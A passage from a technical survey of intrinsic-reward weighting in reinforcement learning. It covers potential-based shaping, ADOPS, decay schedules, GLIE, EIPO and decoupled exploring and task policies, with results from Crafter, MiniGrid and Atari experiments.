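In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an intrinsic reward stops fading. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game like *Minecraft*, with 22 achievements such as collecting iron or making a stone pickaxe. Every ten steps, a language model suggested five goals. The agent learned a model of the game and used it to practise in imagined sequences. It earned an intrinsic reward when the description of an imagined event was close enough to a suggested goal.

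The standard version set each reward by applying random network distillation to the text of the goal, so the reward shrank as the goal became familiar. For comparison, Liu and colleagues froze the network that measures familiarity, which kept the reward for each goal constant. The agents with constant rewards did slightly better early in training but significantly worse later. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because an agent with a constant reward can keep repeating simple tasks instead of learning new ones.

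The scaling factor on the intrinsic reward, which plays the role of β, stayed at 1 in both versions, so a fading reward did better than a lasting one with the same constant weight. The experiment does not show whether lowering the weight on the constant rewards would have worked equally well. Liu and colleagues also rescaled the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, so reaching a familiar goal gave a smaller reward than reaching a new one, but the total intrinsic reward need not have gone to zero.

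In other tests, doubling the scaling factor was catastrophic even though the rewards still faded, while halving it reduced performance only slightly. Performance also dropped significantly when the agent could earn the reward for the same goal several times within one imagined sequence.

### Potential-based shaping

A reward can also last for ever without conflicting with the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this for rewards of the form

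F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state and Φ, called the potential, is a function that assigns a number to every state. Their theorem holds that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This property is called policy invariance. The theorem applies to tasks that go on for ever and to tasks that end in a state the agent cannot leave.

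The proof depends on a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

This sum telescopes, so after T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. The second term goes to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded. Every policy therefore collects the same total, −Φ(s₀), from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies depends only on the task reward.

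In the two-room example, suppose the agent starts in a hallway and stays in whichever room it picks. Let Φ be 5 in room B and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Entering room B earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Each later step there earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −4.5. The early reward and the later penalties cancel, so room B is still worth 8 and room A is still worth 10. Multiplying the potential by β scales the reward and the penalties equally, so any constant β leaves these values unchanged.

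The shaping reward can still greatly affect learning. With a potential that rises towards the desk, the parcel robot earns a reward as soon as it moves in the right direction. To write such a potential, the designer has to know roughly where the desk is.

If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the agent gains by finishing in a state with a high potential. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode removes this incentive. Later researchers also allowed the potential to depend on time or on the agent's action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes that an action-dependent potential leaves the best policies unchanged only if the learner removes the potential from its final value estimates.

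### Shaping with curiosity and novelty rewards

The original theorem does not cover novelty and curiosity rewards, because they depend on the agent's whole history and often come from neural networks that are still learning. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) compares seven earlier shaping methods and classifies none as usable with intrinsic motivation.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a conversion that works for many of these rewards. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards as usual during an episode, and a penalty at the last step cancels them. If U is their discounted sum and N is the number of steps, the penalty is U/γᴺ⁻¹, which has a discounted value of U. At any point in the episode, the penalty will cancel whatever intrinsic reward the agent goes on to receive, and the agent can no longer change what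 it has already received, so the intrinsic reward gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

The method requires episodes that end and intrinsic rewards that do not depend on later actions. It kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training in two tasks: a small grid puzzle with a locked door and a walk along a cliff edge.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the idea to generalized reward matching, which can subtract each intrinsic reward without waiting for the end of the episode. It must subtract every reward in full, adjusted for discounting, and never before the agent earns it. With a delay of D steps, it subtracts γ⁻ᴰ times the reward the agent earned D steps earlier. With no delay, the intrinsic reward cancels out entirely, and a delay as long as the episode gives the method of Forbes and colleagues. The paper proves that this family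 includes an equivalent of every invariant potential a designer could construct by hand.

These methods have a weakness in long episodes that the theorems do not cover. With γ = 0.99, an agent that has collected a discounted intrinsic return of 1 receives a final penalty of about 2.7 in a 100-step episode, but about 23,000 in a 1,000-step episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents rarely score without intrinsic reward. The agents that received the penalty at the end of the episode never scored, though each version was run only once. Generalized reward matching worked best with a delay of one step, but over ten runs it still did significantly worse than unmodified random network distillation.

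The same paper proposes a method, ADOPS, that corrects the intrinsic reward only when it would mislead the agent. The agent keeps separate estimates of extrinsic and intrinsic value. V is the value of following the current policy from a state, and Q is the value of taking a particular action first and then following that policy. If the action is worse than the current policy for the task, so that Q_E < V_E, the agent adds this correction to its reward:

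min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − Q_I − ε)

The subscripts E and I stand for extrinsic and intrinsic, and ε is a tiny positive number. The correction is zero if the action still looks worse with the intrinsic reward included. Otherwise it is negative and just large enough to make the action look slightly worse. If the action is at least as good as the current policy for the task, an opposite correction keeps the intrinsic reward from making it look worse.

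Suppose the agent in the two-room example currently picks room A, and β = 1. Room A is worth 10 for the task and has no intrinsic value. Room B is worth 8 for the task and 5 in lasting intrinsic reward, so its uncorrected total is 13. The correction is 10 − 8 + 0 − 5 − ε = −3 − ε, which lowers room B's total to 10 − ε. Room B keeps almost 2 units of intrinsic value, whereas potential-based shaping would cancel all 5. The intrinsic return can therefore depend on what the agent does, as long as the best action stays the same.

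ADOPS can be used with episodes that never end and with intrinsic rewards that depend on later actions. Its proof assumes accurate values and a training method that does not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Real agents have to estimate these values, and their estimates are poor early in training.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, over 20 runs each, all versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than the earlier methods that preserve the best policies. They also scored higher than plain random network distillation, and the paper reports that this difference was significant for a version that phased in the correction over training (p = 0.038). This version leaves the intrinsic reward at full strength while the agent's value estimates are still poor.

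The comparison also included agents whose weight on the intrinsic reward fell to zero halfway through training. They did well at first, but their performance dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The agents evidently still needed the intrinsic reward at that point. A method that guarantees the right objective can therefore end with a worse policy than one without that guarantee. All of this evidence comes from one game and one type of intrinsic reward.

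### A drive as a shaping reward

The reward for relieving a need, D(h) − D(h′), looks like a shaping reward, and it almost is one. Take the potential to be Φ = −D, so that a state with less need has a higher potential. The shaping reward is then D(h) − γD(h′), and

D(h) − D(h′) = [D(h) − γD(h′)] − (1 − γ)D(h′)

The part in square brackets cancels over time and leaves the best policies unchanged, provided that the state includes the need h. The rest is a small penalty at each step, proportional to the remaining need. With γ = 0.99, this penalty is 1 percent of D(h′).

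Adding up the reward over the robot's life gives a discounted total of

D(h₀) − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ D(hₜ₊₁)

The first term depends only on the starting state. The second is a weighted average of all future values of D, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. If D lies between 0 and 1, the intrinsic returns of two policies can therefore differ by at most 1. With an ordinary intrinsic reward between 0 and 1 per step, they could differ by up to 100 at γ = 0.99. A constant β can thus reduce the extrinsic return by at most β, rather than 100β.

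A robot that keeps its missing charge at 0.3 instead of 0.8 lowers D from 0.64 to 0.09, which raises its mixed return by 0.55β, or 0.055 at β = 0.1. For that gain, the robot would delay a delivery due in 10 steps by about 6 steps, but not by 20. The drive matters less to an agent that looks further ahead. A robot that delivers a parcel every 50 steps has an extrinsic return of about 1.5 at γ = 0.99 and 19.5 at γ = 0.999, but the drive can shift its return by at most β in both cases.

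In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) reached the same conclusion from physiology. They prove that when γ is below 1, the behaviour that maximises an animal's discounted reward from relieving its needs also minimises the discounted sum of its deviations from the set point. When γ = 1, the total reward depends only on the first and last internal states, so an animal could come close to starving and lose no reward as long as it ate at the end. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount future rewards.

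The cancellation also works for needs that grow back. Metoyer's searched reward uses a weighted sum of squared needs as its drive, and Metoyer shows that the total reward over an episode is bounded for every policy and every γ up to 1. When all the weights are positive, as in the reward that the search selected, the total can't exceed the drive at the start, about 0.64, so an agent can't earn more than that by repeatedly letting its needs grow and relieving them.

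This depends on penalizing the agent when its needs grow as well as rewarding it when they are relieved. If the parcel robot earned 0.55 for every recharge and lost nothing as the battery drained, recharging every 50 steps would give it a discounted return of about 1.4, counting from the first recharge. It would have an incentive to waste energy so that it could recharge more often, and the argument for lowering β would apply in full.

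### What policy invariance costs

An invariant reward can guide learning but cannot change the agent's final preferences. Suppose the parcel robot can take two equally fast routes to the desk, and one passes a charger that adds charge without slowing it down. If the robot never needs the extra charge for its deliveries, exact shaping leaves the two routes equally good. ADOPS does the same, because it requires every action that is best for the task to remain best. The ordinary drive reward favours the route past the charger because of the small penalty that does not cancel.

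This is no loss for an exploration bonus, but for a drive it depends on what the designer wants. If an empty battery stops deliveries, the task reward already favours recharging in time, and shaping can help the robot learn this sooner. But if the robot should always keep 30 percent of its charge in reserve, even when deliveries never require it, no invariant reward can make it do so. The designer must then either accept a reward that changes the best policy or make the reserve part of the task.

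## Decay schedules and adaptive weights

If an intrinsic reward neither fades nor cancels out, and its weight β is high enough to mislead the agent, the designer can lower β during training. A decay schedule lowers β by a rule set in advance. An adaptive weight depends on what the agent observes, so it can also go up. Either way, the agent needs the intrinsic reward until it has found the extrinsic reward, and nobody knows beforehand when that will be.

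### Four schedules

In these formulas, t counts steps or episodes, β₀ is the starting weight and F is the planned length of training.

- Linear: βₜ = β₀(1 − t/F)
- Inverse: βₜ = β₀/t
- Exponential: βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ, where ρ is the fraction of the weight lost at each step
- Sigmoid: βₜ = A + (β₀ − A) / (1 + exp(−16B(1 − t/F)))²⁰

The sigmoid comes from *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*. In it, A is the final weight and B controls how abruptly the weight drops. The table shows the share of the starting weight that remains during a training run of 1,000 episodes. For the table, the exponential schedule halves the weight every 100 episodes, and the sigmoid has B = 0.5 and A = β₀/100.

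| Schedule | Episode 100 | Episode 300 | Episode 500 | Episode 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Inverse | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Exponential | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Sigmoid | 99% | 93% | 70% | 1% |

Only the linear schedule reaches zero. The inverse and exponential schedules approach it, and the sigmoid levels off at A. The remaining weight does no harm if it is too small to change the agent's choices.

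The same threshold limits how long a schedule is useful. The parcel robot's detour through the storeroom was worthwhile only while β was above about 0.08. If β starts at 0.1, the detour is worthwhile for about 420 episodes with the sigmoid schedule, 180 with the linear one, 30 with the exponential one, and only the first episode with the inverse one. Once β falls below the threshold, the bonus no longer helps a robot that has not learned what is in the storeroom, even though β is still well above zero.

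### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

There is a theoretical condition on how quickly exploration may die away. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied learners such as SARSA, which estimates the value of each action from the agent's own behaviour, exploratory moves included. Their condition, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" or GLIE, has two parts:

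1. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value.

The first part is necessary because SARSA updates its estimate for an action only when the agent takes that action, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The second part makes the agent act on what it has learned.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* summarises two convergence results that Singh and colleagues proved for SARSA. Its estimates converge to the values of the optimal policy if exploration satisfies GLIE, and to the values of a fixed policy if the agent follows that policy throughout. Both results also require a learning rate that decays at a suitable speed.

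Estimates still converge under persistent exploration, but to different values. Suppose the parcel robot follows a fixed policy that includes a random move on 5 percent of steps. SARSA converges to values that account for occasional falls down a staircase, so a route beside the stairs has a lower value than it would for a robot that made no random moves.

The speed of decay matters because the agent must never stop exploring. Suppose an agent has four actions and, on its nth visit to a state, picks one at random with probability 1/n. The expected number of times it randomly picks a particular action is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)/4, which grows without limit. If the probability is 1/n², the expected total is only about 0.41, so the agent may never try that action. If the probability is 0.99ⁿ, the expected total is about 25. A linear schedule that ends at zero also gives a finite total.

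Some agents instead choose every action at random, favouring those they value more. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) shows that this preference must grow without limit for the agent to become greedy, but not too fast. Growth proportional to the logarithm of the number of episodes, n, can be slow enough, because the probability of the least valued action then falls only as fast as 1/n.

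An algorithm can satisfy GLIE with very little exploration. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) proves that its algorithm satisfies the condition, with a bound on exploration that shrinks roughly as (log t)/t. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.7 percent after 1,000 steps and 0.0014 percent after a million.

GLIE restricts how the agent chooses actions, not what reward it receives, so an agent with a constant β can satisfy GLIE and converge to the best policy for the mixed objective. For SARSA to reach the best task policy, the intrinsic reward must become negligible and the agent must have another source of exploration, such as random actions whose probability slowly decays to zero.

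The guarantee holds only for small problems. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an agent with a very large or continuous set of states and actions cannot try every action in every state infinitely often, so the guarantee no longer holds. Designers of such agents have to find a workable schedule by experiment.

### How fast the weight should fall

*Go Beyond Imagination* uses exponential decay even though its bonus includes a visit-count term that fades by itself. That term fades slowly because every episode has a new maze. The paper chose ρ separately for each type of puzzle so that the intrinsic reward would be large at first and close to zero at the end.

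Their decay rates ranged from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per step for a small puzzle with a locked room to 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the hardest maze. The weight therefore halved every 460,000 steps in the small puzzle and every 14 million in the maze. On the twelve-room puzzle, 10⁻⁶ was too fast and 5 × 10⁻⁷ too slow, so they settled on 8 × 10⁻⁷. A designer could easily miss such a narrow range without trial runs.

The right decay speed also depends on how misleading the reward is. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, rewarded simulated walking robots for reaching states similar to those in recordings of a demonstrator. They treat this as an intrinsic reward, although it relies on outside data. The reward for each state stays the same throughout training.

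The demonstrator for a robot called HalfCheetah was poor, and a fast decay worked better. The demonstrator for another robot, Walker2d, was only slightly worse than an ordinary trained agent, and a slow decay worked well. Malomgré and Simoens could estimate a suitable rate because they knew how well each demonstrator performed. A designer who adds a curiosity bonus to a new task usually has no such measure of how much the bonus will conflict with the task.

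### A driving agent with a physiological reward

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) was an early study to compare constant and decaying weights on a reward modelled on bodily responses to danger. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while a finger sensor recorded their pulse. When a person is startled, blood moves away from the extremities and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave from the camera image, and it predicted smaller waves near walls and in tight turns. The driving agent received this prediction as its intrinsic reward, so it received less reward in situations that had stressed a human driver.

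McDuff and Kapoor wrote the total reward as λ times the extrinsic reward plus (1 − λ) times the intrinsic reward, which corresponds to a relative weight of β = (1 − λ)/λ on the intrinsic reward. The extrinsic reward depended on speed, distance travelled or reaching a goal, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −10. With a low λ, the agent stayed safe by hardly moving, while a high λ gave better driving on the task but took longer to train. The best constant value was around λ = 0.25, or β = 3.

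For the decaying version, McDuff and Kapoor set λ = 1 − 1/N in episode N, so β was 1/(N − 1). The first episode had no extrinsic reward, and β then fell from 1 in the second episode to 0.1 in the eleventh and about 0.01 in the hundredth. On the speed task, this agent's episodes lasted much longer than those of the agent with a constant β of 3, so it avoided collisions for longer. They explain that the agent optimised for safety first and quickly learned not to crash.

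The decaying weight was also lower than the constant one from the second episode on, which could explain part of the improvement. But agents with low constant weights in the same study did not learn to avoid collisions nearly as well, which suggests that the strong early reward mattered. The agent still had an incentive to drive safely after β had become tiny, because the task reward included the penalty for collisions.

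### Constant, scheduled and adaptive weights in MiniGrid

In 2022, *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* compared several weighting methods on five puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. It used three training runs per setting. Besides the constant weight and the sigmoid, it tested an adaptive weight:

βᵢ = β₀ min(Gᵢ/H, 1)

Gᵢ is the intrinsic return from the latest batch of experience, and H is its average over all batches so far. If the latest batch yields only a quarter of that average, the weight drops to a quarter of β₀. A windowed version computes H over only the latest 1,000 batches.

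This adaptive weight need not end at zero. If the intrinsic return levels off, the average catches up with it, Gᵢ/H returns to 1, and the weight returns to β₀. The rule therefore eventually restores the full weight for lasting intrinsic rewards, which are the ones the argument for decay is about.

The study tested visit counts, random network distillation and RIDE as intrinsic rewards. RIDE rewards actions that greatly change the agent's representation of what it observes, and reduces the reward for places already visited in the same episode. The table shows how many millions of steps agents needed to reach the optimal average return in some of the puzzles.

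| Reward and puzzle | Constant | Sigmoid | Adaptive | Adaptive, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE, seven small rooms | 2.49 | 5.20 | 2.89 | 2.54 |
| RIDE, seven large rooms | 4.00 | 3.73 | over 30 | 3.88 |
| RIDE, KeyCorridor | 6.63 | 6.42 | 5.93 | 4.70 |
| RIDE, ObstructedMaze | 30.88 | 29.27 | 27.65 | 28.00 |
| Random network distillation, KeyCorridor | 10.83 | 9.24 | 6.02 | 7.47 |
| Visit counts, KeyCorridor | over 30 | 22.91 | over 30 | over 30 |

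RIDE agents trained with a constant weight reached the optimal average return on all five puzzles, even though a constant weight is supposed to be a problem when the intrinsic reward can persist throughout training. RIDE's reward can persist because its formula does not depend on how often the agent saw a place in earlier episodes.

The windowed adaptive weight cut RIDE's time on KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key and unlock a room, from 6.63 million steps to 4.70 million. On the seven small rooms, the sigmoid schedule took 5.20 million steps, more than twice as long as the constant weight. Decay probably had little to do with that difference, because if the planned length was 20 million steps, as in an example curve in the study, the weight was still at about 95 percent of its starting value after 5.2 million. Chance is a more likely explanation, since there were only three runs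 per setting.

The results for visit counts on KeyCorridor are better evidence for decay. Agents with the sigmoid schedule reached the optimal return after 22.91 million steps, while agents with a constant weight did not reach it within 30 million. If training was planned to last 30 million steps, the sigmoid had reduced the weight to about 7 percent of its starting value by step 22.91 million.

The adaptive weight based on an average over all of training failed with RIDE on the seven large rooms. The study suggests that very high intrinsic returns early in training inflated the average and kept the weight too low later on. The windowed average avoided this failure.

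Changing the reward itself often made more difference than changing its weight. Another set of runs used a visit-count reward that was reduced for places the agent had already visited in the same episode. With this reward and a constant weight, agents solved KeyCorridor in 3.99 million steps and solved the other four puzzles. No weighting method solved ObstructedMaze within 50 million steps with the original visit-count reward.

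### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* replaces the schedule with a constraint. Its method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), maximises the mixed objective only among policies that earn as much extrinsic return as the best task policy:

maximise J(π) subject to E(π) = E(π₀)

J is the mixed objective, E is the expected extrinsic return, and π₀ is the best policy for the task. In the two-room example, only room A satisfies the constraint, however high β is. Under the constraint, unlike under exact potential-based shaping, the intrinsic reward can still break ties between policies that are equally good for the task.

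The agent does not know E(π₀), so EIPO trains two policies and compares them. The task policy learns to maximise extrinsic return. The mixed policy learns from the reward (1 + α)eₜ + iₜ, where α is a multiplier that cannot be negative. Dividing by 1 + α shows that this is the usual mixed reward with β = 1/(1 + α). Training repeats three steps:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task policy learns from the resulting experience until the objective stops improving.
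2. The task policy acts, and the mixed policy learns from that experience until the objective stops improving.
3. EIPO compares the extrinsic returns of the two policies and updates α by the rule α ← α − η[E(mixed) − E(task)], where η is a step size.

When the mixed policy earns less extrinsic return than the task policy, α rises and β falls. The reverse happens when it earns more, because its exploration has apparently found something useful.

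In the two-room example, let α start at 0.5, which makes β about 0.67. Room B is then worth about 8 + 5 × 0.67 = 11.3 on the mixed objective, so the mixed policy chooses it. That policy earns an extrinsic return of 8, while the task policy earns 10 in room A. With η = 0.1, each update raises α by 0.2. After six updates, α is 1.7 and β is about 0.37, just below the threshold of 0.4. The mixed policy now chooses room A, so the two extrinsic returns are equal, α stops changing, and β stays at about 0.37 instead of decaying to zero.

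In practice, the method relies on approximations. Each policy learns from the other's experience, which works only if the two behave similarly. The constraint also compares the mixed policy with the current task policy, which may be far from the best one.

In a small navigation test, the agent earned extrinsic reward at the top of a map, while dots appearing at random along a bottom corridor kept producing novelty. With a constant weight on random network distillation, the agent did worse than one with no intrinsic reward. With EIPO, α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the extrinsic reward, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO had the highest average return over five runs.

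#### Results on Atari games

The main experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method on each. The researchers measured the probability that a run of one method would outscore a run of another on the same game, counting ties as half and averaging over the games. An agent with a constant weight on random network distillation had a 0.49 probability of beating an agent with no intrinsic reward, so the intrinsic reward made no difference overall on this measure. EIPO's probability was 0.65.

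EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a linear decay schedule, a consistent but moderate advantage. The linear schedule did better overall than a constant weight, but it lowered the weight in the same way in every game. EIPO also trains a second policy, so the weight is not the only difference between the two methods. Another method in the comparison trained two similar policies without the constraint and did no better than a constant weight. This suggests that the constraint accounts for much of EIPO's advantage.

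In *Carnival*, a shooting gallery game, α fell late in training, so the intrinsic reward gained influence, and EIPO's score jumped at the same time. A schedule that only lowers the intrinsic reward's weight could not have made this change. EIPO's mean score was 5,534, compared with 4,791 for the linear schedule and 5,019 for the agent with no intrinsic reward.

Some of the harm attributed to constant weights comes from the scale of the rewards. In *James Bond*, an agent with a constant weight scored 3,972, compared with 13,416 for an agent with no intrinsic reward. Rescaling the extrinsic reward by its variability during training removed this gap without any decay, and an agent with a constant weight then scored 13,474. With the same rescaling, an agent using the linear schedule scored 12,322.

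Decay also brought no clear gain in the 30 games where intrinsic reward had helped. The average score relative to an agent with no intrinsic reward was 427 for the rescaled constant weight, 384 for the linear schedule and 436 for EIPO. A few games with very large ratios dominate these averages, and the confidence intervals of the averages overlap almost completely.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the linear schedule scored 2,217, close to the 2,500 of the agent with the rescaled constant weight. But in the ADOPS experiments, performance on the same game collapsed as the weight approached zero halfway through training. Whether decay hurts performance on this game therefore depends on the schedule and training set-up, which differed between the two studies.

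EIPO's gains were less consistent when prediction error replaced random network distillation and the settings for α stayed the same. This version did poorly in the racing game *Enduro* because EIPO could not turn the intrinsic reward off completely. With β = 1/(1 + α), the weight reaches zero only if α is infinite. When an intrinsic reward conflicts strongly with the task, the remaining weight can still hurt performance.

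### A separate weight for each state

All the methods above apply one weight everywhere at a given time. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that an agent may know one part of its environment well and still need to explore another. In their method, a small neural network assigns a weight β(s) between 0.1 and 2 to each state s, and the total reward is

eₜ + 0.001 β(sₜ) iₜ

The network learns to increase the correlation between the weighted intrinsic reward and the extrinsic return that follows, so the weight should be high where surprising events tend to come before success. A second term in the network's training objective pulls the weights towards 1.

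Nguyen and Nguyen compared this method with five constant weights on MiniGrid puzzles, using five runs for each. It matched or beat the constant weights on four of the five puzzles, mainly through faster and more stable learning rather than better final performance. In two puzzles with doors, most of the state weights gradually fell to the minimum of 0.1 by the end of training. The network learned this decay without a schedule, but the minimum kept the weights above zero.

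On the fifth puzzle, a large empty room with a single goal, the method had no clear advantage. The extrinsic return was almost always zero, so there was nothing to correlate with the intrinsic reward, and the weights stayed close to their initial values. The method therefore adapts least when extrinsic reward is hardest to find, which is when the agent most needs help exploring. Correlation can also be misleading, because a robot near the desk will soon make a delivery whether or not it explores there. The network may therefore raise the weight where exploration contributes nothing.

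The way this method processes the intrinsic reward also makes the weight more important. It subtracts the batch average from each prediction error, divides by the standard deviation and replaces negative values with zero. If all prediction errors shrink a hundredfold, the processed reward stays almost the same, so a curiosity reward that would otherwise fade lasts. In the experiments, intrinsic rewards with a constant weight remained roughly constant throughout training. Rescaling a fading bonus in this way may therefore create the need to decay its weight.

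Another approach is to adjust the weight directly to maximise extrinsic return. In *Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation with Decision Awareness*, Lee and Chung found that common intrinsic rewards were highly sensitive to the ratio between intrinsic and extrinsic reward in MiniGrid. Their method adjusts the weight during training, and they report stable results without tuning for each task.

### Tests with a fixed task and an end

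These experiments support lowering the weight in many cases, but they do not show that it must reach zero. Agents with constant weights solved all five puzzles in the MiniGrid study, and EIPO, which can raise the weight again, did better than a schedule that only lowers it.

In all of these experiments, the task stays the same and training has a planned end. Exploration in the last few steps is useless because the agent has no time left to use what it learns. Researchers can use such experiments to measure how much exploring too long hurts performance, but not how much it hurts to stop exploring before something new appears.

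Suppose the parcel robot takes one step per second and its weight decays at the rate that *Go Beyond Imagination* used for the twelve-room puzzle. The weight halves about every ten days. If a new wing of the building opens after 100 days, the weight will be about a thousandth of its starting value, and the robot will have almost no added incentive to look inside.

The adaptive methods would respond differently. If the robot entered the new wing, the unfamiliar corridors would increase its intrinsic return, and the MiniGrid study's adaptive weight could go back up to β₀. EIPO would raise the weight only after the mixed policy started to earn more extrinsic return than the task policy. Nguyen and Nguyen's method would keep at least its minimum weight, but it could not learn that the new wing was useful until exploring there led to deliveries.

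The linear and sigmoid schedules have a more basic problem, because their formulas require F, the planned length of training. F has no obvious value for a robot that will keep working and learning for as long as its parts last.

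## Separate policies for exploring and for the task

The argument for decay depends on the assumption that a single policy must optimize both rewards. An agent can instead train an exploring policy on the mixed objective, with a constant β, and use its experience to train a task policy on the extrinsic reward alone. The task policy then has the right objective from the start, regardless of β. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization also trains two policies, but compares them to adjust the weight.

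### Learning from another policy's experience

Learning about one policy from the actions of another is called off-policy learning, and Q-learning is the standard example. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

e + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where e is the extrinsic reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The agent's actual next action does not appear in this formula. Q-learning can therefore learn the optimal policy even from an agent that acts at random, provided that the agent explores enough, as *Learning to Act*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains.

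In the two-room example with β = 1, the exploring policy settles in room B, where the intrinsic reward never fades. If that policy has also spent some time in room A, a Q-learner that ignores the intrinsic reward can learn that room A is worth 10 and room B only 8. The task policy then picks room A, even though β is still 1.

A curiosity-driven policy does not always explore enough. For example, a robot that watches a flickering lamp all day collects no data about the route to the desk. Viteri and colleagues constructed a simple environment in which an agent can maximise a count-based, prediction-error, empowerment or information-gain reward and still not collect the experience most useful for evaluating other policies.

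### Decoupled RL

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate policies make the choice of weight and decay rate matter less. Only the exploring policy acts during training. The task policy learns at regular intervals from the experience that policy collects, without the intrinsic rewards.

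One version of the task policy uses Q-learning with a neural network. The others use policy gradients, which normally require experience from the policy being trained. To learn from the exploring policy's experience, they weight each step by the task policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the exploring policy's. If those probabilities are 90 percent and 10 percent, the step counts nine times. If the exploring policy's probability is only 0.1 percent, the step counts 900 times and can outweigh the rest of the update.

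The experiments used two kinds of task. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a square grid one row at a time, going left or right at each step, and earns a reward of 1 only in the bottom right corner. To get there, it has to go right every time, so random moves succeed about once in 1,000 episodes on a grid of 10 rows and once in a billion on a grid of 30. Exploring and doing the task both lead the agent towards that corner. In Hallway, the agent has to walk to a goal and stay there. Some versions have empty cells beyond the goal, so a novelty bonus draws the agent away from the reward.

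Schäfer and colleagues varied the weight from 0.01 to 100. On the smallest DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled methods came close to the best possible return at almost every weight, while agents with a single policy were more sensitive, particularly to high weights. The decoupled methods were also less sensitive to the decay rate. In Hallway the improvement was slight, and no method learned much at very high or very low weights. The weight still affects whether the exploring policy finds the goal and stays there long enough to collect useful data.

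In one DeepSea task and two Hallway tasks, decoupled agents needed up to 40 percent fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents to reach high returns. But on the DeepSea grid with 20 rows, the best single-policy agent averaged a return of 0.74 over training, compared with 0.42 for the best decoupled agent. The Q-learning version of the decoupled agent averaged about zero or less in every Hallway task.

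Schäfer and colleagues attribute the unstable results to a mismatch between the task policy and the data it learns from, which the exploring policy collects. Some drops in return coincided with extreme ratios between the two policies' action probabilities. The policies differed more when the exploring policy was trained on intrinsic reward alone. The task policy still solved the small DeepSea grid, even though the exploring policy never earned high returns there, but the task policy did worse in a hallway. Penalizing the difference between the policies reduced the instability. However, the penalty ties exploration to the task again and adds another weight for the designer to choose.

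### Why good data may not be enough

The mismatch can impair learning even when another agent has learned the task from the same data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical neural networks on Atari games. Both networks in a pair learned from the same experience in the same order, but only one chose the actions. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately.

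Ostrovski and colleagues trace the failure mainly to actions that are rare in the data. A neural network has to estimate their values from similar cases, and its estimates are sometimes too high. An agent in control tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate, but a passive learner never gets this correction. When 10 to 20 percent of the passive learner's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 percent it disappeared. A task policy may therefore need to control the agent some of the time to learn the task properly.

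Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, trained a good task policy without using it to collect data. Their exploring policy kept its novelty bonus throughout. At the end, they trained a new task policy from scratch on all the collected data, using a pessimistic method that avoids relying on actions the data barely cover. An ordinary learning method failed on the same data because its value estimates exploded.

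In one test by Sobol Mark and colleagues, simulated walking robots received a task reward only for reaching a goal. Robots trained without an exploration bonus never reached it. Policies trained with the bonus succeeded in 27.5 percent of trials on average, and task policies retrained without it succeeded in 73 percent. Retraining also replayed successful steps more often, which may explain part of this gain. In a separate comparison, a policy retrained from scratch with the bonus did much worse than one trained on extrinsic reward alone. The benefit therefore came largely from removing the bonus, not just from starting again.

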